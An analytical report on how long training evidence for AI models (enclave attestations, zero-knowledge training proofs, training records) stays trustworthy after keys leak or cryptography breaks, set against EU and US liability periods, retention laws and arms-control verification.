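# Durability of training attestations after enclave keys leak or cryptographic assumptions break

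## What training evidence shows and how it can lose its value

Training evidence is anything an AI developer offers to show how it trained a model. Outsiders can learn little about the data or computing power used in training by inspecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observed that customers and regulators therefore rely on the developer's reputation, and that states building militarily significant systems may not trust one another's claims. A court in a liability case, or an inspector under an international agreement, may first examine the evidence a decade or more after the training run, and by then someone may have learned to forge it.

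Most claims about training concern compute, data or procedure. A compute claim states a maximum number of arithmetic operations for the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for checking rules on large runs by monitoring compute. A data claim concerns what went in or what stayed out. The exclusion claim in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) is demanding because it requires that the developer trained only on a public trust's collection. A developer could cheat by starting from weights it had already trained on private data, which would also make a compute count too low. Procedure claims can be quite detailed. The proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) show, among other things, that the developer used no forbidden sample, skipped or reordered no update and kept within its quotas.

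### Fingerprints and signatures

Much of this evidence depends on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string to commit to the file's content without releasing the file, which is called a hash commitment. Cryptographers want any commitment to be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later pass off different content as the original (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A hash alone hides a predictable file badly, because an outsider can guess the content and check whether its hash matches. Developers who want to prevent this add a random number to the file before hashing it.

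A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer computes a value from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. As Maniatis, Giuli and Baker explain in *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping*, the check establishes that someone who knew the secret key signed the document. It does not establish who that was, so a signature made by a thief with the stolen key also passes.

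### Three kinds of evidence

An enclave attestation is a signed report from secure hardware about which program ran inside a protected area of a processor, the enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so even the operating system cannot read it. As code and data load, the hardware hashes them into a running value called the measurement. It then signs a report of the measurement with its attestation key, which certificates link to the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), an outsider first compares the measurement with those of programs known to be trustworthy, then verifies the signature against the vendor's public key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a version for training from the company EQTY, in which keys inside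 the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded and of a session key. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later.

This arrangement is harder to use for large models, because most enclaves in use are in CPUs while GPUs do most of the arithmetic. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives that arithmetic to an untrusted GPU and has the enclave recompute random parts of it. In every variant, a valid report proves only that a holder of an attestation key signed it. The report's claims about the training follow if only the hardware holds that key.

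A training proof relies on mathematics, whereas an attestation requires trust in a hardware vendor, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then computes a short proof that the declared training procedure produces the model from the dataset. The checker learns nothing else about either. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system for an image network with 10 million parameters. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the training lasted. Generating the proof takes 15 minutes per training iteration, so proving 100,000 iterations one after another would take nearly three years, for a network far smaller than current language models.

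The newest work proves less because a proof of full training takes so much computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider such a proof impractical for large language models. In their method, the developer commits to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. An auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint scores on them. For the operations that their prototype covers, this took 41 to 59 seconds on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof is useful, but it does not cover any of the training run, so it cannot support a claim about compute.

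A proof is worth having because of its soundness, the property that nobody can prove a false statement. Balan and colleagues use "proof" only when soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, and "argument" when it holds only against a prover with limited power. *zkLLMPoT* has the limited kind, because its definition covers only efficient cheating provers. A faster machine or a better algorithm may one day make it feasible to produce the false proofs that limited soundness now rules out. Soundness also covers less than a layman might expect. It concerns the committed dataset, and *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes the case of a developer who invents that dataset.

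A training record is the most conventional of the three. The developer keeps the data, code, random seeds, logs and a series of checkpoints, and a checker later reruns parts of the training. In the scheme that Choi and colleagues describe, the checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the batches that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Hardware noise makes every run slightly different, so the checker has to accept small deviations. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training. Checking samples takes far less (their methods can add as little as 1.3% of the original compute), but it will almost certainly miss changes to only a few data points.

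A developer can fabricate training files, so keeping them is not enough. It could present the finished weights as the "random" starting point of a run that never took place. Choi and colleagues address this by having the developer commit to the seed in advance, but they concede that their methods as a whole are not provably robust. An older design, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), has the developer arrange the details of training in a tree of hashes and sign the top hash, so that later changes can be detected. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a chained log during training and replay randomly chosen steps. They tested this on language models of up to 2 billion parameters, and a run of that size took at most 1.19 times as long. However, their fast version depends on an obfuscated program that signs the log, and they assume that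 the trainer cannot forge or copy it. Such a record again depends on a secret that someone might extract, much like an attestation key.

### Disclosure and forgery

Cryptography can fail by revealing secrets or by allowing false claims to pass. Liang and colleagues define protection against each failure separately. Soundness must hold against a trainer who lies, and zero knowledge, the secrecy property, must hold against an auditor who follows the procedure but tries to learn hidden information. For the other kinds of evidence, too, losing secrecy is separate from losing protection against false claims.

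| Kind of evidence | Secrecy fails when someone | Forgery becomes possible when someone |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | reads data or weights out of the enclave | obtains an attestation key |
| Training proof | works out the weights or data from the proof | can produce an accepted proof of a false statement |
| Training record | leaks the stored files | can build a false record that survives recomputation |

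If a rival steals the weights in 2035, the developer suffers, but its old evidence is as good as before. Only forgery matters for the durability of evidence. (An attestation key is a secret too, of course. Its leak matters here because of what the thief can sign with it.)

A future cryptographic break also affects encrypted files and attestations differently. An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted file today and read it in 2040 with a better computer, and nothing anyone does in between can take the copy back. Someone who first becomes able to forge attestations in 2040 can't start any earlier, so a forgery is useful only if it passes as older than it is, and an honest party can try to prevent that backdating.

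### Three dates

Whether that attempt succeeds depends on the order of three dates. E is the date by which the evidence provably existed. B, the break date, is the first date anyone could forge evidence of that kind, whether or not others knew. V is the date somebody checks the evidence.

Suppose that on date V a checker holds a file that passes every test. Either it is genuine or someone forged it on some date t. Nobody could forge before the break, so t cannot be earlier than B. The checker has the file in hand, so t cannot be later than V. A forgery therefore needs a date t with

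B ≤ t ≤ V.

If the file is checked before the break (V before B), the checker can rely on it. After B, undated evidence is no longer safe, even when it comes from an honest developer, because a genuine file made before the break looks just like a forgery made after it. Maniatis and colleagues point out that a signer can escape a contract by claiming that a thief signed it, and that a signer whose key a thief did use cannot disown what the thief signed.

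A timestamp moves the upper limit. It is independent evidence that the file existed by a certain date, and a forger must have finished by then. The condition for forgery becomes

B ≤ t ≤ E.

If E comes before B, there is again no such date. This condition does not involve V, so it doesn't matter whether the check takes place one year after the break or fifty. Undated evidence is the special case in which E equals V, because the checker knows only that the file exists now.

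This works only if the timestamp itself still holds on date V. Many timestamps are signatures made by a timestamping service, so they have a break date of their own. A thief with the service's keys can issue backdated timestamps, as *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warns. *SealClub* (2022), a scheme for authenticating paper documents, uses timestamps to keep documents issued before a key theft valid, but this protection fails if the timestamping key is also compromised. A timestamp usually covers the file's hash, so the hash function must also remain secure. Services can make timestamps less dependent on a single key, and a later timestamp can protect an earlier one.

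E is the date supplied by a "proof of existence", which BIS (2024), the Indian standards body, defines as evidence that an object existed at a specific time. E has to come from a source other than the signer, because a forger can write the same date into the file as an honest signer would. ETSI (2021), the European standards body, calls a date written by the signer a "claimed signing time" and notes that it is not independent evidence.

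A genuine timestamp does not always prove that a signature was made before a given time. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker 2009), written for the US standards institute NIST, works through the possible orders of events. If the signer obtains a timestamp and then signs the document together with it, the result proves only that the signature came after the stamped time, which is also true of a later forgery. A second timestamp, covering the finished signature, proves that the signature existed by then. (In April 2025 NIST proposed to withdraw Barker's document because other bodies had published fuller guidance, but this reasoning holds regardless.) For training evidence, somebody therefore has to timestamp the signed report or the finished proof, not just the training data. Delay weakens the evidence, because a report from 2027 that nobody timestamps until 2033 has an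 E of 2033.

### A model trained in 2027 and disputed in 2040

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2027 under a limit of, for example, 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and claims to have complied. In 2040, a claimant in a liability case or another party to an agreement alleges that the run exceeded the limit. The developer presents an enclave attestation from 2027 in which an approved counting program reports a total below the limit.

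Suppose first that the attestation key stayed inside the hardware until it leaked in 2032 (B), and that the report is checked in 2040 (V). Without a timestamp, the report no longer proves anything, because anyone with the key could have written it after the leak. The developer could have forged it to hide a breach of the limit, or an opponent could have forged one that shows an excess. A court that checked the same report in 2030 could have ruled out this kind of forgery. If the developer had the report timestamped in 2027, E precedes B by five years, and the report is still valid evidence in 2040 as long as the timestamp is still valid. A timestamp from 2034 would not help, because the report could have been forged between the leak and the timestamp.

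Now suppose the developer owned the machine and extracted the key in 2026. In 2027 the developer trains with ten times the permitted compute, signs a false report and has it timestamped the same afternoon. B is now 2026 and E is 2027, so there was time to forge the report before it was timestamped. The timestamp correctly shows that the report existed in 2027, but the report was false from the start. Better or earlier dating would not have helped. Neither would an early check, because an inspector who looked in 2028 would have accepted the report.

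In 2040 a court may be unable to tell the two histories apart. If the 2026 extraction first comes to light in 2032, the court has the same evidence as after an ordinary leak in 2032. It has a report with a valid timestamp from 2027 and news five years later that the key was compromised. Maniatis and colleagues call this an inherent shortcoming of digital signatures: before anyone reports a compromise, a thief's timestamped use of a key looks the same as the owner's. B can be no later than the date the break becomes public, but it may be earlier. The timestamp settles the matter only if the court has some reason to believe that the key was still safe in 2027.

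Training proofs and training records don't rely on an attestation key, but a timestamp protects them only if it predates the ability to forge them. If a quantum computer first breaks the mathematics of a training proof in 2035, a proof timestamped in 2027 is still good evidence, provided that the timestamp doesn't depend on the same mathematics. The timestamp gives no protection if the proof system needed a secret for its setup and somebody kept that secret in 2026, because that person could have forged the proof before it was timestamped. Similarly, a training record whose hash was timestamped in 2027 is safe from a method, first discovered in 2035, for building false records that survive recomputation. But a developer that already had such a method in 2027 could have committed to a false record on the day the run ended.

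## How long liability rules and agreements need the evidence

In the running example, a court examines the evidence thirteen years after the training run. Whether that gap is realistic depends on how late a claimant may sue. For an agreement between states, it depends on how long the agreement runs and how far back its inspectors may look.

### Injury claims in the European Union

For injuries in Europe, the periods come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, so a company that develops and sells an AI model can be liable as a manufacturer. Only people can claim, not companies, and their claims can cover death, personal injury (including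 medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products from before that date, so a product first sold on the 9th would have fallen under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to the 8th. A model trained in 2027 comes under the new rules.

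An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. A separate ten-year limit, the long-stop, starts when the product goes on the market and runs whether or not anyone has noticed an injury. Someone who discovers an injury nine and a half years after release therefore has only six months to sue. A case filed in time can continue after the ten years end.

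The long-stop is 25 years if the injured person could not sue within ten years because the personal injury was latent. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, describes these as cases in which medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge. The longer period does not apply to damage to property or data, however late the owner finds it.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Under the European Union's definition, a modification can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases risk, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Where product safety law has its own threshold, that threshold applies instead. Some fine-tuning would probably qualify. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model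 and sells the result becomes liable as its manufacturer, and may need evidence about a training run it did not carry out.

When a claimant shows that a training limit was breached, the court presumes that the product was defective only if the limit is a mandatory safety requirement that lawmakers intended as protection against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The developer may rebut the presumption with evidence such as a 2027 report that shows compliance. Old evidence could also support the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

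The court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for example because of technical complexity. The developer may rebut these presumptions too.

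### Copyright claims in the United States

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work three years to sue after a claim accrues, with no long-stop. Most federal appeals courts count from the day the owner discovered the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. In Warner Chappell v. Nealy (2024), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that this is correct, and held that an owner who sues in time can recover damages however old the infringement is.

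This means a developer may have to prove, many years later, what its training data did not contain. Authors can't see a developer's dataset, so one might first learn in 2045, from a leaked file list or a former employee, that a developer may have copied her books in 2027. The developer might then have to show that its dataset did not contain them. It can argue that she should have found out earlier, but the statute sets no date after which it can safely discard the evidence.

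### The lifetime a liability case requires

Where the law does fix a maximum, the evidence has to last for

**lifetime needed = delay from training to market + longest claim period + length of proceedings.**

The first term is necessary because the legal period starts at release, while the evidence dates from training. The last term runs from the filing of the claim to the last day a court may examine the evidence, including any appeal. The directive does not limit this term. Five years is a reasonable assumption for a case with technical experts and an appeal, and any error in it changes the result by the same amount.

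Suppose the developer finishes training in 2027 and releases the model in 2028. A user suffers an ordinary injury and files a claim in 2038, just before the ten years end. The final judgment comes in 2043. The evidence has to last 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 years, so a check in 2040 falls within that period.

Suppose that hospitals use the model to plan radiotherapy, and a fault in it leads to excessive doses that cause cancers two decades later. Patients can file until 2053, and the last judgment may come in 2058. The evidence must therefore last 1 + 25 + 5 = 31 years. If the attestation key leaks in 2032, a timestamp from 2027 has to protect the report for another 11 years in the ordinary case and 26 in this latent-injury case.

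The first term can also grow. If a company substantially modifies the 2027 model and sells the new version in 2033, six years pass between the original training and the relevant release. The lifetimes become 21 and 36 years for any dispute that depends on the original run.

These figures are maximums, and most cases will probably end much sooner. But a developer choosing a form of evidence in 2027 does not know which injuries will surface late, so it has to plan for the maximum or accept the risk.

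### What developers have to keep

A developer could keep its evidence for 31 years voluntarily. The record-keeping laws require much less.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation covering training and testing (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The requirement remains after this summer's amendments and appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

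Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after release and to protect it from "unintended alterations" (text reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025)). That wording covers a corrupted disk or a careless edit, but not a developer that deliberately rewrites its own file, which is the case a court would worry about. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories keep risk management records for at least ten years and serious incident reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

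Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must also keep their documentation for ten years after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to postpone this duty before it took effect. *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. The same article lets member states decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt within that period.

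The documentation under the AI Act describes the training run and includes a figure for the compute, but the developer reports that figure itself. The Act does not require a training record that a checker could recompute, so a developer can delete every checkpoint and still comply fully.

American lawmakers have been moving towards shorter periods. California's SB 1047 would have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the California State Assembly described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower. SB 53 sets a flat five-year period, which covers only information that developers redact from the documents they must publish. It doesn't say when the five years start. It defines a frontier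 model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the running example, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so evidence about the first run alone could not show that a model stayed below the threshold.

New York made a similar change within a few months. The first version of its RAISE Act, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required developers to keep the safety protocol and test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The test records had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. For a model in use from 2028 to 2035, developers would have had to keep them until 2040. Of the requirements in these laws, this would have been the closest to a duty to keep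 evidence that others can recheck, though it covered tests and not training. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same five-year rule for redacted information as California's law.

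| Rule | What it governs | End date for a model released in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability, ordinary injury | Filing a claim | 2038 |
| EU product liability, latent injury | Filing a claim | 2053 |
| US copyright | Filing a claim | None fixed |
| EU code of practice | Keeping earlier versions of model documentation | 2038 |
| New York and California | Keeping redacted information | 2033, if the period starts at publication |

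A developer that keeps only what the EU code specifies could delete the old documentation in 2038. A claimant could still file an ordinary claim that year, and the judgment could come five years later. Other duties may apply, and New York's act leaves them intact (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). One is the general rule in US courts that a party must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. A latent injury does not trigger that duty, because nobody expects the suit.

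The EU's presumption of a defect may not fill this gap. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it still has. A developer that lawfully deleted its files in 2038 could argue in 2053 that it has nothing to disclose and so has not refused disclosure. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for cases of excessive difficulty, which requires first showing that a defect was likely.

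### Treaties and how far back they look

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, entered into force in February 2011 for ten years. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in full, so it ended in February 2026. Its inspectors mostly needed evidence about the present. They counted missiles and warheads that existed on the day of the visit, and if they doubted an old count, they could make a new one. A training run, however, is over by the time anybody asks about it, and inspectors cannot determine from the finished weights how much compute it used.

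Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its standard agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the parties made permanent in 1995. But the agreement only requires the state to keep its accounting and operating records for five years. Inspectors visit regularly and close the accounts for each period, so they seldom need older records.

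Agreements do need old evidence when a state joins late. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had to establish whether this was all the country had ever made. A pilot plant at Valindaba had produced the material, without inspectors watching, between 1978 and the plant's closure in 1990. The question became more urgent in March 1993, when President de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

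The inspectors reconstructed the plant's output from its operating records and talked to people who had worked in the programme. Their first uranium balance showed a discrepancy. After more work on the records, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The oldest records were about fifteen years old at that point, and no safeguards rule had required South Africa to keep them. Without them, the agency would have had far less evidence.

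The Chemical Weapons Convention goes back further, requiring each member to declare the chemical weapons factories it has had at any time since 1 January 1946. The convention has no end date and entered into force in 1997, so the first declarations covered 51 years.

### What proposals for AI agreements leave open

An AI agreement would probably resemble the South African case in that powerful models would exist before inspectors arrived. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system of training proofs and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips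 to take six to ten years. A model trained in 2027 would predate all of these, so any evidence about its training would have to come from whatever the developer had chosen to preserve.

Both proposals are much more specific about how to create evidence than about how long to keep it. Peigné and colleagues want governments to be able to use the training record to enforce rules, but the abstract of their paper gives no retention period. Harack and colleagues suggest network hardware that would let the inspected state keep the data while the inspecting state holds hash commitments to it. They also give no retention period when they introduce the idea. A commitment is useless once the inspected state has deleted the file it refers to, so a state that wanted to hide something would benefit from a rule that let it delete old files.

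The lifetime formula also works for an agreement if the delay to market is replaced by the delay until the agreement enters into force, the claim period by the agreement's duration, and the proceedings by the inspectors' investigation. Suppose an agreement starts in 2032, lasts fifteen years like New START, and allows two years for an investigation, roughly what South Africa required. Evidence from 2027 then has to last 5 + 15 + 2 = 22 years. If the agreement has no end date, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the formula gives no finite lifetime. The parties would have to keep renewing the evidence or agree on a date after which nobody may reopen old runs.

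They could also avoid much of the problem by checking early. In one design described by Harack and colleagues, the hardware encrypts a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side. The developer can't use the model until the inspectors finish their checks and hand over their key, so the evidence has to withstand forgery for only days or weeks. This would work well for new runs, as long as everyone continues to accept the result of the first check. It doesn't help with models trained before the agreement. A later government that suspects the first inspectors missed something would also have to recheck the original evidence, which by then might be decades old.

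### Whether courts need evidence that nobody can forge

Lawyers have good reason to doubt the assumption above that evidence loses its value once forgery becomes possible. Courts have always worked with evidence that people can forge, such as paper contracts, emails and laboratory notebooks. A judge asks who kept the document, who saw it at the time and whether it fits with the other evidence.

A developer that used ten times the permitted compute would have a lot to fake besides the attestation. The electricity bills, the cloud invoices and the purchase orders for chips would all have to match the lower figure. So would the engineers' messages from that year, and the engineers themselves would have to lie in court and risk punishment. On this view, a leaked key in 2032 makes the report from 2027 weaker evidence but does not make it worthless. The court would treat it as one document among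 many. (EU law even presumes that certain timestamps carry the correct date, which gives the court something to start from.)

A judge can also order the developer to produce the training data instead of relying on the report, and protect the developer's secrets by other means. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a commentary on the new directive, the court can, for example, restrict access to documents, limit who attends the hearing or allow redacted copies. If the evidence is gone, the judge can still decide the case using the rules on presumptions and the burden of proof.

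Testimony can settle whether the developer had already extracted the attestation key by the time of the report, which timestamps cannot do. The court can call the technicians who had access to the machine, and one of them may reveal that the key was extracted.

This argument is strong for disputes within a few years of the training run, but it weakens with time. An engineer who was 35 during a run in 2027 is 66 when a latent-injury case ends in 2058. She may be dead, or may have worked for several other companies and remember little about one run. Cloud providers and power companies will have thrown away their invoices. The developer may no longer exist, a possibility the AI Act covers in its rule on bankrupt providers. Most of the supporting evidence was never meant to last thirty years, so the court would have to rely more on the signed report at a time when the report had become easier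 to forge.

Custody is also a weaker safeguard for training files than for wills. When a will is disputed, the court can ask a notary who has no stake in the outcome, whereas training files usually stay with the developer, the party with the most to gain from changing them.

The presumptions can also produce the wrong result when a court cannot tell a forged report from a genuine one. They penalise a developer that withholds evidence, but a developer that hands over a forged report appears to have disclosed it. An undetected forgery may even rebut a presumption that would otherwise have decided the case for the injured person. An honest developer could lose a case it ought to have won, because its genuine report from 2027 may no longer persuade anyone in 2058. A presumption settles who bears the loss when the facts are unclear, but it does not establish how the developer trained the model.

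Even so, courts can probably manage with imperfect evidence over the 16 years of an ordinary claim if some independent records survive. That is much more doubtful over 31 years.

Rival states are in a harder position because they share no court that could order either government to open its data centres, or punish its engineers for lying to an inspector. A government is also unlikely to sign an agreement that presumes it guilty whenever a file is missing. Inspectors can still interview staff and compare records, as they did in South Africa, but South Africa had already given up its nuclear weapons and wanted the world to believe it.

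Harack and colleagues point out that a state breaking an agreement can show inspectors one information system and run a second one in secret. They also find that intelligence and satellite images are of limited use for detecting what a computer has calculated. Power consumption can reveal a hidden data centre, but it reveals very little about the computations inside. The inspecting state can still check some things independently, such as whether a declared data centre exists and roughly how much electricity it used. But for the details of a particular run, it depends on evidence from the other side. It must be able to test that evidence without trusting the people who supplied it, and under an agreement as long as New START it might have to do so 22 years after the run.

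## The case for enclave attestations dated before any leak

Supporters of enclave attestations can argue that a report with a reliable date from before a key leak is still good evidence afterwards. This is their reply to the concern that attestations seem a poor choice for evidence that has to last 16 or 22 years, because anyone who obtains the attestation key can sign false reports. Supporters can add that developers can already buy the hardware and that it adds little overhead to ordinary computation.

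Gloria Z (2026), a proponent of enclaves, argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that they are practical now because cloud providers already rent them out and AI companies use them to sell privacy to customers. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the industry's name for an enclave.) By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

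Gloria Z considers an auditor who requests fresh reports from running machines. The third point, that an archived report from 2027 can still be trusted after a leak in 2032, follows from the order of dates in the running example. It holds if the key was still safe in 2027, the timestamp is still valid in 2040, and somebody has kept everything needed to check the report.

The reported overheads are encouraging, although none comes from a large training run. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, says its GPUs run at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection switched on, but this is a vendor's best figure and applies to running a finished model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests properties of training as well as use, on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and reports an overhead below 11% for common operations. Even if the overhead were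 several times larger at full scale, hardware attestation would still add far less than the training proofs of Abbaszadeh and colleagues.

The hardware is also easy to buy. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the protected mode on the company's last three generations of GPUs, with no changes to the customer's code. Tools that use this mode to produce evidence about training are less mature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warns that one such tool, AICert, was still under development in August 2025 and should not be used in production.

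### From the program to the manufacturer

Suppose the developer in the running example runs the approved counting program in an enclave on an Intel server. As the program loads, the processor hashes it to produce the measurement. When training ends, the program writes a manifest, a short file with the operation total and the hashes of the dataset and the final weights. The processor then produces a report containing the measurement and the manifest's hash.

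*Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the other contents of the report in SGX, the enclave system that Intel introduced in 2015. These include the platform's security version, the software's version and signer, and whether the enclave ran in debug mode, which lets an operator read and change its memory. An Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.

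A chain of certificates connects the key to the manufacturer. On AMD's processors, for example, AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key (Gurevin, Jin and colleagues, *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees*, 2022). The checker needs only the root key in advance.

A genuine chip may still run firmware with a known security flaw, so the checker also needs revocation lists and status data. After Intel fixes a flaw, machines without the fix eventually get the status "out of date". A fully updated machine can also get a warning, for instance if its owner left hyper-threading on, which lets two programs share a processor core. Another warning means the program inside the enclave needs protections of its own. Intel's certificate service supplies no data on whether the program has them, so the checker has to read the source code.

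GPUs produce reports separate from the processor's. An Intel service verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, handling up to eight GPUs per request. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 requests.

All this establishes which program ran, but not whether it counts correctly. Gloria Z considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely failure. If the number of GPUs comes from a settings file that the hardware doesn't measure, the developer can enter a smaller number and get a false total with a genuine signature, even if no key has leaked.

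The operator could also start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and train there without the counting program. For a claim about one released model, a well-designed program can guard against this by requiring random starting weights, and the released weights must match the hash in the manifest. The problem is much worse for an agreement that limits all training in a data centre. Gloria Z roughly estimates that a hidden 1% of a 10,000-GPU centre would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days.

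### Why a nonce does not date a report

An SGX report contains no date. Amazon's enclaves include the time in their reports, but someone who stole the key could enter any date, so the developer still needs an outside timestamp on the finished attestation.

To make sure that a report is new, the verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave, which includes it in the report. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the verifier knows that the enclave produced the report after the request. An operator therefore can't pass off an old report from a machine that has since changed.

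A nonce is convincing only to the verifier who picked it. A court that finds one in a 2027 report can't tell when somebody chose it or whether there was a verifier. The developer could have made it up in 2027, and a forger could make one up in 2035. Even if the court trusts the verifier's notes, they show only that the report came after the request.

A nonce could still be useful alongside a timestamp. If the developer used a public random number as the nonce, such as those some institutions publish at regular intervals, anyone could confirm the earliest possible date of the report, and the timestamp would give the latest.

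### What to save for a check in 2040

According to Gloria Z, an auditor today needs the program's source code, the expected measurements, a fresh report and the certificates for the keys. An auditor in 2040 can't request a fresh report from a machine scrapped years earlier and may not be able to download the rest, so someone has to save all four in 2027.

| What to save | What the checker does with it |
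|---|---|
| Quote and manifest | Reads the measurement and the operation total |
| Certificates up to the root key | Connects the attestation key to the manufacturer |
| Revocation lists and firmware status | Sees whether the manufacturer had withdrawn the key or knew of holes |
| Reference measurements | Identifies the approved program and firmware |
| Source code | Finds out what the program counted |
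| Compiler, libraries and build instructions | Rebuilds the program and compares its measurement |
| Verification software | Runs the checks in the form used in 2027 |

NVIDIA runs separate online services for verifying its GPUs' reports, supplying reference measurements and checking whether certificates have been revoked. The developer would have to save the responses from all three, as well as the original GPU reports.

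Rebuilding the program may be the hardest part. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm. Small differences between builds of the same source code produce different hashes, and if the rebuilt program has the wrong measurement, a checker cannot link the source code to the program that ran. It would be safer for an outside expert to rebuild the program in 2027, while the tools still work, and add a signed result to the archive.

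The timestamp has to cover the certificates and status data as well as the quote. Otherwise, a developer could generate a key on an ordinary laptop in 2027, sign a false quote with it and have only the quote timestamped. The quote would be worthless at first because no certificate would connect the key to Intel. But if a quantum computer let the developer forge Intel's root signature in 2036, the developer could make a certificate for the old key and date it 2027. The false quote would then appear valid, with a genuine timestamp from 2027. Courts can prevent this by accepting only certificates timestamped before the break. Revocation lists also need timestamps from before the break, because a developer whose key Intel had revoked could later forge a list that omits it.

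The checker also has to apply the rules as of 2027. Current status data would mark the old machine as out of date, and its certificates will probably have expired by 2040, but neither fact means the quote was invalid when the hardware signed it. The archived data show what the manufacturer knew at the time. If researchers later find that the 2027 firmware already had a serious vulnerability, the court has to consider whether the developer could have exploited it then.

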